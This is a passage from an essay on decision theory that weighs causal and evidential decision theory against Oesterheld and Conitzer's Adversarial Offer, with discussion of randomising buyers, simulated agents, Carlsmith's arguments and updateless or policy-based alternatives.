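Most of the buyer's improvement comes from randomising. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that a causal agent that can randomise unpredictably, and insists on a ratifiable policy, will buy each box half the time. This earns $0.50 on average, even if the agent is certain it is real. Thinking that it may be simulated adds only about $0.17, by giving it a reason to sometimes buy nothing.

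As in the earlier game with a seller, the new beliefs don't help if the real buyer must make the same choice as the simulated one. Buying nothing is then best, but it isn't ratifiable. The same problem arises if the seller empties both boxes whenever it sees the real buyer tossing a coin. Deliberate randomising then loses money, and buying nothing still isn't ratifiable.

Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest another way to revise the buyer's beliefs, without simulations. The buyer might use a set of probability distributions, including one under which the first box is probably empty and another under which the second probably is. If it judges each act by the distribution that is worst for that act, it buys neither box and still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. But this also changes the decision rule, because the buyer no longer maximises expected value under a single distribution.

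### Vindication or coincidence

The causal theorist can claim the version with a prediction run as a success for CDT. The agent didn't need a new rule of choice. Once it noticed that its act might affect the seller's prediction, CDT permitted the policy that was best in advance. On this view, critics who complain that causal agents lose money to predictors have often left a causal path out of the problem. CDT takes that path into account when the problem includes it, and without such a path the agent can't influence the prediction.

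Critics can answer with a second seller who runs no simulation. She uses old brain scans to work out the probability of each choice the buyer could make, then draws her prediction at random with those probabilities. Every policy has the same expected profit as it does against the first seller, so buying each box a third of the time is still best. But a causal agent that is certain it is real will settle on buying each box half the time, and earn $0.50 on average instead of $0.67. Critics can then ask why the seller's method should matter when it doesn't change what any policy earns.

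The causal theorist will say that the method determines what the agent can affect. If the agent follows the better policy against the second seller, each box is full two-thirds of the time. Buying one is then worth $1 on average, and refusing wouldn't fill the boxes. The critic will say that agents who always accept this extra dollar end up with less money. This is the old dispute over Newcomb's problem, with smaller sums. The agreement in the first case shows that problems that involve prediction runs are weak counterexamples to CDT, but it doesn't answer a critic who thinks the two sellers call for the same policy.

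An agent can't settle the dispute by asking which theory it would be useful to adopt. *Can you control the past?* (Carlsmith 2021) gives the example of a predictor who pays people millions to believe that Paris is in Ohio. They might have good reason to modify themselves to believe it, but the belief would still be false. Similarly, CDT can recommend becoming an agent that follows another theory without implying that the other theory is correct. Carlsmith instead rejects CDT because defecting against a perfect copy seems to him plainly wrong at the moment of choice. A causal theorist who doesn't share that judgement won't find another reason to reject CDT within CDT itself.

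Oesterheld and Conitzer also rely on a standard from outside CDT when they call the Adversarial Offer a devastating counterexample to its orthodox, two-boxing form. They assume that a good theory shouldn't lead an agent to give up money voluntarily and foreseeably. They acknowledge that EDT can be inconsistent over time too, for example when both boxes are transparent. But they think CDT's inconsistency is worse because nothing happens between Monday and Tuesday that should change the agent's view of the purchase.

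An agent that switches to EDT may still have to change its beliefs, since EDT with thirding is vulnerable to anthropic mugging. Switching to double halfing would help the agent in those cases, but that is no evidence that double halfing is correct.

Updateless theories avoid both the expected loss and the certain one in the Adversarial Offer. They also treat the two sellers alike if they count non-causal links. But they need a standpoint from which to judge policies. Barnett's *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* defends a policy-based version of CDT that keeps the causal account of dependence but lets an agent's policy affect predictors and simulations. The agent must then sometimes refuse to condition on what it has observed, which Barnett considers a virtue when the agent needs to give reliable assurances.

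Oesterheld and Conitzer show that choosing a standpoint can be awkward for an agent that follows whatever policy it would have committed to, on causal grounds, before its first decision. Suppose a predictor scans the agent on Friday and offers it Newcomb's boxes on Saturday. If the agent's first decision is on Saturday, it takes both boxes. But if it also decided on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, its first decision came before the scan, so it takes only one. Cooper and colleagues point out that one could also take a standpoint before the agent's birth and imagine choosing its genes. If the agent counts evidential links as well, the date matters less, but the agent must still decide which of its present knowledge to set aside. Carlsmith, who favours something like this approach, finds it extremely unclear which standpoint is right.
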